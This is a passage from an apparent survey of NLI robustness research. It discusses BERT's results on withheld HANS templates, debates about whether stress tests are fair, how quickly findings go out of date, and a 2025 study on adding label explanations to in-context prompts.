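HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and the new training pairs covered all of them, so BERT could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments. In each, they left six kinds out of the training data and tested BERT on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on some of the omitted kinds.

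| Withheld kind of pair | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" / "The lawyers advised the manager" | entailed | 100 | 96 |
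| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | not entailed | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | entailed | 100 | 3 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | entailed | 100 | 0 |

BERT handled the adverbs well, giving different answers for "probably" and "certainly" although it had trained on neither kind of pair. But it seems to have learned a crude rule for "unless" and "because". Before the extra training, it accepted nearly all the clauses after "because" and half of those after "unless". Afterwards, it rejected nearly all the clauses after either word.

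When the only passives in the training data were entailed, BERT labeled non-entailed passives as entailed too. When the only passives were non-entailed, it labeled entailed passives as non-entailed. McCoy and colleagues think that in the second case BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 withheld kinds of non-entailed pair, but fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 entailed kinds. The overall average therefore rose from 55% to 64%, where chance is 50%. The extra training did generalise, but much less than the near-perfect scores on familiar templates suggest. Each experiment used one training run, and BERT's scores on parts of HANS vary widely between runs, so the individual figures are less reliable than the averages.

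A separate dataset of comparative sentences, which HANS lacks, gave a similarly mixed result. In one example, a cat is "not more nasty" than a dog, and swapping the two animals makes a non-entailed pair. On non-entailed pairs, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

McCoy and colleagues mostly attribute BERT's original failure on HANS to its training data, MultiNLI. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a sentence's subject from its object, yet it failed every HANS example that swaps the two. It probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI that inference depends on it. However, the tree-based model SPINN did better than ESIM on some parts of HANS with the same training data, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the overlap rules that a different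 model can use better.

### Are the tests fair?

One objection to the tautology tests is that nobody writes "and true is true". Naik and colleagues reply that their annotators agreed with the official labels. That answers the worry that the labels are wrong, but it doesn't show how often a model would fail in normal use, where such clauses hardly ever occur. The tests are therefore better for finding out what a model relies on than for predicting its error rate.

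The noise tests on SQuAD face a similar objection, because they can damage nearly every word of a passage, while real typists make far fewer mistakes. The results for fully shuffled words are therefore a poor guide to how models handle ordinary typing. But milder tests also lowered accuracy, including the one that misspells a single word of the hypothesis, so the harshness of the SQuAD tests is more a reason to doubt the size of the problem than its existence.

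A deeper objection is that a test may require something the training data never taught. Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, hold that a test is fair only if the training set supports the generalisation it requires. Otherwise, several rules may fit the training data equally well, and a model can fail the test even though the rule it learned is consistent with that data.

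HANS partly accounts for this. It would be unfair to test a model on "the doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" if "believed" appeared in its training data only in phrases like "I believed the man". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each of the relevant constructions. A model trained on MultiNLI has thus seen the grammar, but it may not have seen enough pairs where the overlap rules fail.

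Researchers still disagree about what makes a test fair. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) discusses the question for COGS, a dataset in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. In one COGS test, phrases such as "on the mat" are attached to the object in the training sentences but to the subject in the test sentences. This test and the two other structural tests in COGS are unfair by Geiger and colleagues' criterion. The 2026 paper replies that the poor results show only that these cases are harder than those that merely put a known word in a new position, not that the task is badly posed.

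It also points out some confusion about whether the criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness. If the criterion is only sufficient, a test that doesn't meet it may still be fair.

For pre-trained models, it is also unclear what counts as the training data. MultiNLI alone may not teach a model that "hate" is the opposite of "love", but BERT has also processed billions of words of ordinary text. An antonym test that would be unfair to a model trained only on MultiNLI could be reasonable for BERT.

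The objection matters most when someone uses a failure to argue that a type of model can't learn a skill. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a finished system, because a wrong answer about a contract does the same harm whether the model couldn't learn the rule or wasn't given the training data to learn it.

### Old failures and newer models

A sound result can also become misleading after a few years. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against citing older models' failures as if they applied to current ones.

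Stress test results can go out of date quickly. The sixteen systems that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 averaged an F1 score of 46.6 under AddOneSent, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. Two years later, the BERT model that Yang and colleagues used as their baseline scored 71.1 without any training on distracting sentences. Citing the 2017 average in 2019 as evidence about current models would have greatly exaggerated the problem, though BERT still scored 20 points lower than on ordinary SQuAD.

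Assuming that an untested newer model has no such weakness would be just as wrong. If it is then given the old tests, a high score could partly reflect memorization, because HANS and the stress tests have been public for years and may have been in its training data.

### Explanations in the prompt

Users of large language models often can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt, usually by putting a few labelled examples before the question. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) tests whether adding explanations to those examples makes models more robust.

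Honda and Oka's prompts contained eight examples. In an earlier version of the method, each example came with an explanation of its correct label. Honda and Oka instead gave a reason, written by GPT-4o, for every possible label. For an NLI pair, the example contained an argument for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction, followed by the correct answer. The model then had to write such arguments for the new pair and choose the label with the most valid reasoning.

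The seven adversarial NLI sets were HANS, Naik and colleagues' stress tests, the three rounds of ANLI, NAN and PISP. Most of the prompt examples came from SNLI, but those for ANLI came from its own training data. In the table, the percentage before the slash is accuracy with ordinary examples, and the percentage after it is accuracy with reasons for every label. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

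| Model | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Average of the seven adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 / 90.3 | 88.1 / 88.9 | 78.3 / 82.4 | 73.4 / 78.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 / 82.7 | 86.9 / 88.4 | 84.3 / 85.6 | 75.7 / 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 / 84.0 | 73.1 / 85.4 | 80.5 / 82.5 | 70.2 / 76.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 / 80.5 | 81.0 / 84.5 | 74.3 / 80.2 | 70.4 / 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 / 66.1 | 74.7 / 81.7 | 66.0 / 68.1 | 60.4 / 64.9 |

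The average gain on the adversarial sets ranges from 1.5 to 6.4 points. On the stress tests alone, the gains are 1.3 to 5.9 points. Apart from Phi-4's, they are about as large as the ordinary variation between different choices of examples. Honda and Oka give a single score for all the stress tests, so the gain could come from any of the tests.

Four of the five models lost accuracy on SNLI, by up to 7.1 points. This resembles the inoculation results where a repair lowers the original score. Honda and Oka suggest that following the patterns in the examples works well when the test pairs come from the same source, and that explanations written by a language model disturb those patterns. They also mention that many pairs in standard NLI datasets have more than one defensible label.

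Much of the benefit may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the explanations. On ANLI, examples with explanations for every possible label raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Telling it to think step by step, with no explanations in the examples, gave about two thirds of that gain. Models that already reason at length may gain less, although DeepSeek-R1, a small reasoning model, still improved. All five models tested are now old. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't directly apply to questions like those in SQuAD.

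These gains suggest that a model may also fail because of how the user presents the task. The new prompt did not change the model's weights or training data, so where accuracy rose, the model must already have had some ability that the ordinary prompt did not bring out.

The explanations sometimes led GPT-4o to give wrong answers. In a sample of 100 ANLI items, it got seven wrong that it had answered correctly when given an explanation of only the right label. In three of the seven, it used knowledge that the premise didn't contain. Honda and Oka also describe an item about a film that had received the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. GPT-4o concluded that the film was not in English, which most readers would accept, but the answer counted as an error because it didn't match the official label.
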